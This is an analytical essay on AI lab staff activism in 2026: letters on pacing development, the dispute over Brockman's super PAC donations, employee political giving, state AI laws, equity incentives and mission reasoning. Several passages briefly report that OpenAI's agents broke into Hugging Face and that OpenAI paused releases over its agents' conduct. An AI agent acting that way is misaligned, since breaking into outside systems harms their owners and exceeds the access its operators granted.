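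Forecasters at the AI Futures Project were less impressed with Amodei's essay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so international coordination would probably be necessary too. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China, whereas Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

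By then OpenAI had its own plan, under which labs would agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses both companies' proposals in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Did the letter cause any of this?

The two companies with the most signers were also the ones that announced delays. This could be because the letter worked, or because their leaders already favored slowing down and so both welcomed the letter and acted on their views. The second explanation fits better with the June statements and with the reasons OpenAI gave for its pauses, which were about what its agents had done.

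Other people were pushing the labs too. In early September, state lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California asked them to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, according to Scott Wiener's office. Coxon's resignation probably reached far more people than the letter did. Even without the letter, there would still have been pressure from the break-in, the lawmakers and the incidents on government websites.

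The letter could still have helped in a way that is hard to detect. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. A chief executive who fears being the only one to slow down might be a little more willing to do so after seeing that rivals' chief scientists had signed the same letter. This explanation is plausible and fits Altman's and Amodei's quick agreement in September, but neither of them needed the letter to find out what the other thought.

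By December, the letter had achieved little of what it asked for. A reader of Mowshowitz's blog had predicted this in July, arguing that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, as in 2023, but that this one was trying to change US government policy. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that such letters give policymakers cover to act. In September, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but he told reporters afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

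## Which way did staff push OpenAI's politics in 2026?

In 2026, some of the OpenAI staff who had demanded Greg Brockman's return to the company in November 2023 objected to his political spending. Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna had pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter AI laws. They paid the first $25 million, and in June 2026 Brockman told staff he had no plans to pay the rest.

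### What Leading the Future campaigned for

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't give the money to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. Donors can also give directly to a campaign, which can spend the money however it likes. But each person can give a candidate only $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

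Fortune (2025) reported that the group launched in August 2025 and planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Its other main backer was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes its targets as candidates who favored stricter AI regulation or limits on new data centers. The group and a sister non-profit, Build American AI, also spent $10 million on a campaign for a federal law that would override state AI laws. The group denies that it wants no regulation, saying it supports federal rules and opposes policies that would stifle innovation.

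Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that imposes safety and reporting duties on the largest AI developers. The group spent about $8.2 million against Bores when he ran for Congress, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Groups that favored AI safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him, but he narrowly lost the Democratic primary in June.

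### The argument inside OpenAI

When Anthropic gave $20 million to a group campaigning for regulation, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told staff in a memo that OpenAI wouldn't make similar donations, Gold reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*. But Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future, and its largest individual donors included OpenAI's president. One employee told Transformer, for *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, that staff pressed Lehane at a tense meeting in May to clarify the company's relationship with the group.

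OpenAI responded publicly on June 1 in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), writing that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." It said that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity and that the company neither directed Leading the Future nor had visibility into its operations. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement and disliked a lot of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, was pleased that employees could now show the post to congressional staff.

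Employees had some reason to stay suspicious. In May, the head of Build American AI had texted Transformer that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given money. OpenAI's post had also condemned astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. Days later, Build American AI admitted that a contractor had been running anonymous fake accounts on X.

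The dispute also took place on OpenAI's internal Slack. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on messages starting June 1, when chief strategy officer Jason Kwon previewed the post for employees. Ten days after the post came out, Brockman wrote to staff that he felt "terrible" about how the super PAC kept reflecting on the company. He added that the couple had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He never announced this publicly, and it became public only when the New York Times obtained the message in September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

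### Did staff change Brockman's mind?

Staff pressure probably contributed to Brockman's withdrawal. Within weeks of the meeting with Lehane, he wrote to employees that he regretted the distraction "for people here". Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that he withdrew "in part because of an internal revolt". Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports tighter rules for AI companies, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

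Brockman also seems to have had his own doubts. In May he told the Wall Street Journal that he didn't agree with all of the group's spending decisions, as Stan notes. Leading the Future had said in February that the second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter of the year, but it hadn't arrived by the end of March, so it was already late before the May meeting. That timing fits with Brockman having doubts, but earlier complaints from colleagues or his own finances could also explain the delay.

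Some of the other suggested causes came after Brockman sent his message in June, so they can't have prompted it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the press reported on staff donations to Guardrails Alliance the same month, and about 100 Democratic campaign workers urged their party to refuse Leading the Future's money in September. These events may have discouraged Brockman from changing his mind again.

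The reversal mattered to the super PAC but did not cripple it. Leading the Future had taken in $75.8 million by the end of June, so another $25 million would have increased its total by a third, but it still had more than $31 million to spend.

Staff had opposed a senior leader and prevailed, whereas in 2023 they had helped restore two. They did it without Microsoft's job offers or a threat of mass resignation. But they did not oppose the whole leadership. OpenAI had already distanced itself from the group, and Lehane had told reporters he was unhappy with some of its activities. Even Sam Altman had given $7,000 to Mark Warner, a senator who introduced a bill to regulate AI. Backing down saved Brockman $25 million and cost OpenAI no revenue. Google's employees lost in April when they asked the company to turn down classified military work, a much more expensive request.

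### Where employees sent their own money

Fearn reports that Wired found seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which opposes Brockman's side. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on reducing AI's harms to society, gave $200,000 of that, and three colleagues gave $5,000 each. Cerón Uribe's other political donations brought his total to at least $428,000. He told Wired that his four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

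Two of the seven appeared in official filings by the end of June, and their $205,000 was more than a quarter of what Guardrails Alliance had raised by then. By October, the group and an affiliated non-profit had raised $11.7 million, according to Curi.

Pho and Waldron (2026) compared staff donations at OpenAI and Anthropic in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. They used federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. The main recipients included Bores and Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind the safety bill SB 1047, who was also running for Congress. A dash in the table means they gave no figure.

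| Recipient | OpenAI employees | Anthropic employees |
|---|---|---|
| Bores's campaign | $86,000 from 16 people | $254,000 from 45 people |
| Wiener's campaign | $93,000 from 17 people | $200,000 from 34 people |
| Dream NYC, a super PAC for Bores | $200,000 from 1 person | $790,000 from 1 person |
| Guardrails Alliance | $205,000 from 2 people | – |
| Public First, a super PAC for AI safeguards | – | $2.2 million from 5 people |

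Anthropic's employees gave far more than OpenAI's, but they gave alongside their bosses. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, donated $1 million to Public First, and Transformer lists $40 million from the company to an affiliated group. An OpenAI researcher who gave $5,000 to Guardrails Alliance helped fund a campaign against her own company's president. The smaller donations from OpenAI employees are therefore better evidence that employees will act independently. Sneha Revanur, whose organization Encode helped organize the July letter on pacing, told Fearn that the donations suggested employees felt able to "flatly oppose the actions of their leaders".

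Jan Leike worked at OpenAI in 2023 and did not sign the letter to restore Altman. He has since moved to Anthropic, so he counts as one of the five Anthropic donors to Public First.

### A few rich donors

These sums are weak evidence of what most employees want. The Wired and Mission Local figures cover at most 40 OpenAI employees, less than 1 percent of the roughly 4,500 who worked there early in the year. The true number is lower because several people gave to more than one recipient. By comparison, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July letter on pacing, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company fired in October.

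The donors also aren't typical employees. Transformer found that many of the largest donors at OpenAI seemed to work on AI safety. It also suggested that effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it will do the most good, may explain some of the giving at both companies. Few recruiters or office managers could afford to donate $200,000, whatever they think about regulation. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that the donors are "a subset of workers that have strong political opinions", with money to give and presumably secure jobs.

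One person can account for most of a company's employee donations. Google DeepMind employees gave at least $320,000 to federal races, and $250,000 of that came from one software engineer.

OpenAI's employees appear to oppose regulation if their political donations are measured in dollars, but to support it if measured by the number of contributions. In early June, Transformer listed $12.6 million in donations from employees. Brockman's $12.5 million to Leading the Future made up 99 percent of that total (his wife had given the other half of their $25 million), but 37 of the 39 contributions went to Bores and Wiener. Neither measure shows what the thousands of employees who gave nothing thought.

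Many people at OpenAI may have agreed with Brockman, even though his was the only listed donation to Leading the Future. An engineer who shared his views had little reason to add $5,000 to Brockman's $12.5 million, while people who disagreed had a much better reason to donate.

Still, a donation is better evidence of what an individual wants than a signature is, because it costs money. Several OpenAI researchers cared enough about AI regulation to spend thousands of dollars on it, and one spent more than most Americans earn in five years.

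### Bills in Illinois and California

Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Their best example is from Illinois, where OpenAI first supported SB 3444, a bill that would have shielded AI companies from some liability for catastrophes. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was markedly weak and unlikely to pass. Employees told the company they were disappointed, and within weeks it had dropped its support for the bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315.

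Illinois enacted SB 315 in July. The law requires the largest developers to pay for annual independent audits from 2028, which neither California nor New York does, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The law also requires these developers to give employees an anonymous way to report concerns, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about them.

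OpenAI then changed its position in California too. In August it asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a safety law it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). At the last minute, it also backed a California bill on independent audits. CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that by September OpenAI was supporting audits at the federal level.

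An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that there was a lot of debate inside the company, but that its policy positions ultimately depend on "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how quickly it is advancing. OpenAI may also have acted out of self-interest, since companies could gain more by shaping the rules than by fighting them once some regulation looked inevitable.

The employees' claim is more convincing for Illinois than for California. In Illinois, OpenAI switched its support to a different bill before its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in can't explain the change. Only weeks earlier, employees had complained about the bill it dropped. Even so, OpenAI may have dropped that bill because it was going to fail. In California, OpenAI asked for a stronger law a month after the break-in, one of the most embarrassing incidents in its history, and might well have done so even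 if no researcher had spoken up.

Some people in Washington believed that the researchers had real power and resented it. A source close to the administration complained to Curi that they had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company was no longer a leader in driving policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. The source is anonymous and evidently preferred OpenAI's earlier politics, so they may be exaggerating. But an OpenAI investor also said that AI chief executives have to embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. If executives believe that, researchers can influence policy without organizing, because the company will try not to upset them.

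### Regulation, speed and party politics

The employees who spoke up, donated or complained mostly wanted more regulation. That is pressure for caution, since outside audits restrain companies, but not for slower AI development. An audit may delay a release if auditors find something alarming, but neither the RAISE Act nor SB 315 was written to limit how fast companies develop AI.

The fight over data centers affects speed more directly, because labs need them to train larger models. OpenAI seems not to have changed course on this issue. Yildirim reports that it is one of several backers of a new group that will work with local politicians to prevent bans on building data centers. The staff complaints that reached the press were about AI laws and the super PAC's conduct. Even if staff won all of those arguments, OpenAI could still get all the computing power it wanted.

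Some of the anger at Brockman may not have been about AI. He and his wife gave a combined $50 million to Leading the Future and to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. *OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor* describes renewed attention to the MAGA Inc. donation in early 2026, after federal officers fatally shot two people during an immigration crackdown in Minneapolis. Tech workers, including several from OpenAI, signed a letter to their chief executives about the crackdown. An employee furious about the MAGA Inc. donation might have welcomed any chance to embarrass Brockman without having an opinion on whether AI companies need auditors.

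Party politics can't explain everything, though. Bores lost to a fellow Democrat, so employees who only wanted to help Democrats had no reason to prefer him. He and Wiener were unusual mainly because they had written AI safety laws. Leading the Future also supported politicians from both parties, including more than 15 Democrats, and Wolfe and Jain criticized the group itself. Most of the donors probably cared about AI safety. The motives of the employees who complained to Lehane or on Slack are less clear, since someone could have joined in because she feared AI, disliked Trump, or was tired of having to explain her company president's funding of attack ads to friends.

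## Do equity stakes push staff towards speed?

OpenAI researchers who donated to campaigns for AI audits were supporting rules that might lower the value of their own shares. Their donations don't fit the common view that lab employees who stand to make millions of dollars from their company's growth won't help slow it down. We should still take that view seriously, because the sums involved have become very large.

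### What staff hold and what they have sold

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. Its staff held about 1.8 billion options, with an average exercise price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion shares' worth of other equity pay, according to company filings cited in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). At the listing price, these holdings were worth nearly $250 billion, an average of around $45 million for each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees.

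That average is misleading because early employees own far more than recent hires, and some of the equity may not have vested. Cameron also cites Hill.com's estimates that nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper, up to 2,800 passed $10 million, and 600 passed $100 million. These estimates come from a model and could be very inaccurate. If they are roughly right, about half the staff hold more than $10 million.

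OpenAI isn't publicly traded, so less is known about its staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year.

Employees of the two companies had already cashed out $14 billion of their shares by June 2026, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026). News came in August that OpenAI had bought back about $7 billion of shares from its staff (Rahmoune, *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*, 2026). The table lists the main sales since the Thrive tender offer of 2023. The terms of Anthropic's 2025 sale come from Maginative's *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation*, the planned 2026 valuation from Bloomberg Law, and the remaining figures from *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), published by the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

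| Sale | Amount | Company valuation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.5 billion | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Up to 20% of each person's shares, and at most $2 million | $61.5 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | Less than the $5–6 billion that investors reportedly wanted to buy | At least $350 billion (planned) |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion |

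金融界 suggests that Anthropic's share sale in early 2026 may have fallen short because some employees expected a better price after the listing. If so, they were right, since the listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, more than four times the figure planned in February, although each existing share gained somewhat less because new shares had been issued. An employee who turned down cash in February was betting on growth, and by November had much more to lose from a slowdown.

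She couldn't sell everything at once after the listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that current and former staff, along with directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 316 million shares from the first day of trading. The filing capped these sales at 10 percent of the group's locked-up holdings, which implies a total of about 3.2 billion shares and options. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists four more release dates between mid-December and early February, and a much larger release after the company reports its 2026 results. Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

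These shares give staff a reason to care about the company's value but little control over the company. Anthropic has issued one special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, to a company owned by its founders.

### The argument as a formula

Suppose an employee's stake is worth V, and a slowdown would reduce its value by a fraction d. She would lose d × V. If she considers only her own interests, she will support the slowdown only if

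**value of the safety gain to her > d × V**

Suppose an employee holds a $3 million stake, about two years of average stock pay at OpenAI. If a unilateral slowdown cut its value by 20 percent, because customers and investors moved to faster rivals, she would lose $600,000. In a coordinated slowdown no rival gets ahead, so suppose she would lose only 5 percent, or $150,000. All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much a slowdown would reduce a lab's value, and the loss must depend on how long the slowdown lasts. A six-week delay like the one Anthropic announced on November 30 would presumably reduce the value by far less than 20 percent.

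Slowing alone may cost shareholders more than slowing with the rest of the industry. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is telling investors in its stock-market filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", meaning that its AI systems improve their own successors. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does. Investors who bought shares on that understanding would probably value them less if the company stopped alone for a year.

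US government agencies value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million, based partly on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. Using $12 million, our employee should accept a $600,000 loss only if the slowdown cuts her chance of being killed by AI by at least 5 percentage points. For a $150,000 loss, the threshold is 1.25 points. If she values the lives of three relatives as much as her own, and AI would kill all four of them together, the thresholds fall to 1.25 points and about 0.3 points.

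A unilateral slowdown is therefore harder to justify, and it would probably also improve safety less, because rivals would carry on. On these numbers, an employee who puts the risk from AI at 1 in 1,000 would reject both slowdowns. One who thinks the risk is 20 percent, and that slowing down would halve it, would accept either. So two colleagues with identical shares could reasonably disagree about whether to slow down.

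The formula also leaves out the chance that an accident ruins the company and makes its shares worthless. If slowing down cut that chance by 5 percentage points, it would be worth about $150,000 to an employee with a $3 million stake. That would cancel the whole financial cost of the coordinated slowdown and a quarter of the cost of the unilateral one. Shares can therefore push an employee towards caution or speed, depending on whether she thinks an accident or a delay is the bigger threat to their value.

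### Signing, striking and selling

Equity should affect the decision to sign a letter less than the decision to strike. If signing raises the chance of a unilateral slowdown by 1 in 10,000, it costs our employee an expected $60. If she is one of a few engineers whose absence would hold up a model, and striking raises the chance by 1 in 20, the expected cost is $30,000, plus whatever pay and unvested shares she loses.

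If a staff campaign for safety is unlikely to succeed, an employee's expected loss on her shares and the expected safety gain shrink in the same proportion, so the low odds don't change which outcome she prefers. They do make it easier for other motives to decide how she acts. An employee whose shares make her slightly prefer speed might still sign a letter because she admires the colleague who wrote it, but she is much less likely to go on strike for that reason.

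Selling shares weakens the financial argument in two ways. If an employee sells a third of her stake for $1 million, a later 20 percent fall in the share price costs her $400,000 instead of $600,000. She also has cash to live on if the company fires her or she resigns.

Very rich employees may care less about a slowdown than moderately rich ones, even though they would lose more money. Suppose one engineer has $3 million in shares and $100,000 in savings, while another has $30 million in shares and $30 million in savings from earlier share sales. A 20 percent fall in the share price costs the first engineer $600,000, or 19 percent of her wealth. It costs the second $6 million, but that is only 10 percent of her wealth, and she will hardly notice it in her daily life.

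If the argument is right, Anthropic's staff should find it easier to dissent after the spring of 2027, when most of them can sell shares. But the money would also make it easier for them to leave, and those who leave lose their say in internal debates.

She may not be free to choose when she sells, either. Before the listing, Anthropic was considering making all employees sell through trading plans with preset schedules, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*. Companies normally require such plans only for top executives and some finance and legal staff. An employee on a preset schedule couldn't quickly sell her shares before joining a strike that she expected to lower their price.

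### Do employee shareholders make companies take more risk?

Research on ordinary companies mostly suggests that equity stakes push staff towards caution. In *Non-Executive Employee Ownership and Corporate Risk* (2015), Bova, Kolev and colleagues found that companies took less risk when employees below the executive level held more stock. A likely reason is that an employee shareholder may depend on one company for both her salary and most of her savings, while an investor can spread her money over hundreds of companies.

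*When Labor Has a Voice in Corporate Governance* (Faleye, Mehrotra and Morck, 2006) also found that public companies in which employees controlled a significant block of shares invested less in long-term assets, took fewer risks and grew more slowly than others.

Options, by contrast, make gambles attractive, because the holder gains when the share price rises above the exercise price but loses nothing more once it falls below. *Non-Executive Employee Stock Options and Corporate Innovation* (Chang, Fu and colleagues, 2015) found that options for ordinary employees were good for innovation, mainly because they encouraged risk-taking.

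Anthropic's staff hold more options than other equity, but the average exercise price is so low that the options behave almost exactly like shares and don't put staff in the risk-loving group. At the November 23 closing price of $87.64, an option with an exercise price of $2.91 would bring in $84.73. A 20 percent fall in the share price would reduce that by almost 21 percent. Only options with an exercise price near the current share price would give their holders much protection from a fall, and therefore much reason to gamble.

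These studies concern financial risk, and for a frontier lab, slowing down may be the financially risky choice. An employee who is nervous about her savings might oppose both a reckless product launch and a year-long pause for the same reason. We also can't learn much from the research about dangers that fall mainly on outsiders. If a model helps a stranger build a weapon, the victims suffer most of the harm, and the share price may reflect only the lawsuits.

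### OpenAI's exit agreements

The most obvious effect of equity at OpenAI was to discourage former employees from speaking out. Departing employees risked losing all their vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, and the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that the agreement even forbade them to mention that it existed. Company documents that Piper published a few days later also let OpenAI exclude former employees from tender offers.

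Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that April, refused to sign. He expected this to cost him equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After the reports, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause embarrassed him. The company promised not to enforce it and released most former staff from their promises.

The exit agreement was a far stronger incentive than worry about the share price. Our illustrative employee loses an expected $60 by signing a letter that might slow her company down. Under the agreement, she could have lost the whole $3 million for one critical post, even if the post changed nothing. She would also have lost it alone, while a fall in the share price hurts every shareholder.

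Kokotajlo later helped organize the "right to warn" letter, so the old agreement can't have silenced everyone, but it probably silenced many people who were less confident or needed the money more. It restricted only criticism, so former employees' public statements before May 2024 are a biased sample of what they thought.

A stock-market listing takes away part of this power, since former staff no longer depend on tender offers, but employers still control unvested shares.

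### Who objected to OpenAI's restructuring?

OpenAI's restructuring gave employees a financial reason to keep quiet. The company wanted to replace its capped-profit system with ordinary stock for staff and investors, which would make it easier to raise money and eventually go public. Its first plan would also have ended the non-profit's control.

In April 2025, former employees objected in a letter to two attorneys general, and twelve ex-employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit arguing that the non-profit's control was essential to the mission. Current staff made no comparable public objection.

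Former employees can hold shares too, so equity alone may not explain why current staff stayed silent. OpenAI bought stock from current and former staff in August 2026, according to 金融界, so some former employees who criticized the company may have risked their own money. But they no longer had to worry about upsetting a manager or losing unvested shares. The contrast between the two groups is therefore better evidence that working at the company discourages criticism than that holding vested equity does. People who leave also tend to be unhappier with the company in the first place.

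Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, came closer than most current employees to publicly opposing the company's restructuring. In October 2025 he criticized OpenAI in public for sending subpoenas to non-profits that had opposed the plan, and said that speaking up was possibly a risk to his whole career. He objected to the company's tactics, not to the restructuring itself. Other employees may have argued against the plan in private, where a boss is less likely to punish them.

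### Shareholders who dissented anyway

Employees who hold equity do not always favour speed. Most of the Anthropic and OpenAI employees who signed the pacing letter presumably owned shares or options, and those at Anthropic were only months away from a listing that would make many of them rich.

A more careful version of the argument still holds, because the letter asked for little that would hurt a shareholder. In the formula, d was small, and any one signature was very unlikely to be decisive.

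A harder test came when Jacob Coxon angrily resigned from Anthropic about ten weeks before the listing. Curi reports that several colleagues who still worked there publicly endorsed his concerns. They were criticizing their own employer's safety practices, and bad publicity just before a listing can lower the share price. They either thought the financial risk was small or didn't let it stop them. But several people out of 5,300 are too few to show what the rest thought, and some of the rest may have kept quiet to protect their shares.

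Curi also notes that the researchers who clash with their executives include some of the best paid in the field. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after a dispute in which it had already lost government contracts. If obedience depended only on the size of the stake, these people would be the most obedient. They may speak freely because they are so hard to replace, or because they are rich enough not to mind losing a few million dollars. Neither explanation would apply to a recruiter with $500,000 in shares and most of her grant still to vest, so dissent among top researchers is a poor guide to how a whole company would vote on a strike.

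Asking staff at one lab to accept a long unilateral slowdown while their shares are still locked up would settle whether equity pushes them towards speed, but nobody has yet done this. The November delay at Anthropic comes closest, but it was short and management announced it.

### Shares promised to charity

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in a program for donating their equity. The company adds three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for every share pledged by newer ones. Staff have pledged an estimated $23 billion, to which the company would add roughly $53 billion.

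An employee who pledges to give away half of a $3 million stake keeps $1.5 million for herself. A 20 percent fall in the share price would cost her $300,000 instead of $600,000. If she cares only about her own money, the pledge makes a slowdown easier to accept.

But people who give away shares usually care what happens to the money. With a three-for-one match, her $1.5 million becomes $6 million for charity, and a 20 percent fall would cost the charities $1.2 million. Suppose a dollar to charity is worth w dollars to her. The slowdown now costs her $300,000 + w × $1.2 million, which exceeds the original $600,000 if w is above 0.25. With a one-for-one match, the break-even point is 0.5. So a pledge makes an employee more willing to slow down only if she cares little about the charities. People who pledge half their shares probably care more than that, so the pledge probably makes them less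 willing.

The estimated value of Anthropic's charitable commitments fell from $156 billion to $144 billion in the days after the listing, as the share price slipped from about $95 to $87.64. Those commitments include a Public Benefit Fund, to which the company gave 5 percent of its shares. Its board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline, so rapid growth would make the fund's shares more valuable and could also bring it more of them.

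The seven founders have separately promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic's filing describes these promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. A founder who revoked her pledge would again have a personal financial interest in her whole stake, so the pledges are weak evidence that money no longer influences the founders.

How staff plan to use their money could matter more than how much they have. Pollard reports that some observers expect the biggest gains to go to charities connected to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI safety. An employee who plans to fund safety research by selling her shares would have less to give if she supported a slowdown, so she could sincerely want the company to keep growing until she has sold them.

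## Does belief in the mission make staff more cautious?

Even employees who own no shares can want their company to grow because they believe its mission serves a larger good. But two colleagues who both want AI to benefit everyone can disagree about whether their employer should slow down.

### Two chains of reasoning

One chain leads from the mission to accepting delay:

1. AI must benefit everyone, including people who never agreed to take the risk.
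2. Humanity could recover from a delay, but perhaps not from losing control of AI.
3. Researchers would use the extra time to make AI safer.
4. The company exists to serve the mission, so it can give up its lead.

All four premises are open to objection. Delay also hurts people who never agreed to it, such as patients whom AI might have cured had it arrived sooner. A temporary pause could become permanent. Extra time may not help much if safety researchers need stronger models to study, and OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that the company's best safety work came from "working with our most capable models". A careless company may also take the lead if a careful one gives it up.

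That last objection is the start of the other chain, which leads to staying in front:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will have a large influence on how things turn out.
3. We are more careful than our rivals.
4. We can use our carefulness only if we stay at the frontier.

The first premise is partly self-fulfilling, because each lab that races gives the others a reason to race. The second may be false if nobody knows how to control such a system, since the winner would then have little influence either. People at every lab can believe the third, that their lab is the most careful, but at most one lab can be. The fourth is doubtful because trying to stay in front may make a lab less careful, and its carefulness was supposed to justify staying in front.

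Some invented numbers show how much depends on these premises. Suppose a careful lab would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it built superhuman AI first, and a careless rival would have a 30 percent chance. If the careful lab quits, the rival is certain to be first, and the risk is 30 percent. If it stays, it has a 40 percent chance of being first, and the risk is

**0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%**

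Staying in the race cuts the risk by 8 percentage points. But if competition makes both labs hurry, and this adds 8 points to the risk at each, the benefit disappears. If the careful lab has underestimated its own risk, and the true figure is 25 percent, staying cuts the total only from 30 to 28 percent. Haste that added 2 points at each lab would then cancel the benefit.

Suppose the careful lab slows down by itself. This halves its own risk to 5 percent, but its chance of being first drops from 40 to 10 percent. The total risk rises from 22 to 27.5 percent, because the careless rival now usually wins. If both labs slow down and both halve their risks, the total falls to 11 percent. An employee who believes these numbers should oppose a unilateral slowdown and support a joint one on safety grounds alone.

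### OpenAI's Charter supports both chains

OpenAI first published its Charter in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". In it, OpenAI also says it would consider its mission fulfilled even if its work only helped others build safe and beneficial AGI.

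In the safety section of its charter, OpenAI makes an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

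The next section of the Charter, however, gives a reason for speed. It says OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". An employee who believes the whole document could therefore use it to defend either slowing down or speeding up.

The promise to assist also has a weakness. OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough to deserve its help, and people who think their own lab is the safest are unlikely to think a rival qualifies. Employees who believe more strongly in the second chain are therefore less likely to think the promise applies.

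OpenAI nevertheless presented this promise to the public as a safeguard, listing it in *Planning for AGI and beyond* among the features meant to align its incentives "with a good outcome". Its later statements of purpose put less weight on safety and on stepping aside. The mission statement in its 2024 tax filing is a single sentence that does not mention safety, as Willison (2026) shows in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. In April 2026, Altman published new principles that left out the promise to step aside, as Desmarais (2026) noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*.

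The new principles still leave room for caution. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". OpenAI could have acted alone to keep the Charter's promise to drop out of the race, whereas the new principles envisage the labs acting together.

Altman also gives a reason besides competition for building quickly. He wants to put AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", and says OpenAI is buying enormous amounts of computing power because of its "fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity". An employee who shares that belief would think a year's delay deprives billions of people of something they need.

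### How the board and the staff read the mission in 2023

When OpenAI's executives warned that the company would collapse without Altman, Helen Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission, and staff criticized the board for the remark in their letter. Toner later told the Wall Street Journal that an OpenAI lawyer had said she would breach her duties as a director if the company fell apart and she hadn't resigned, according to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023). She considered this intimidation. She believed the directors' duty was to the non-profit's mission, which "comes first". The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI* also reports her view that the mission didn't by definition require the for-profit company.

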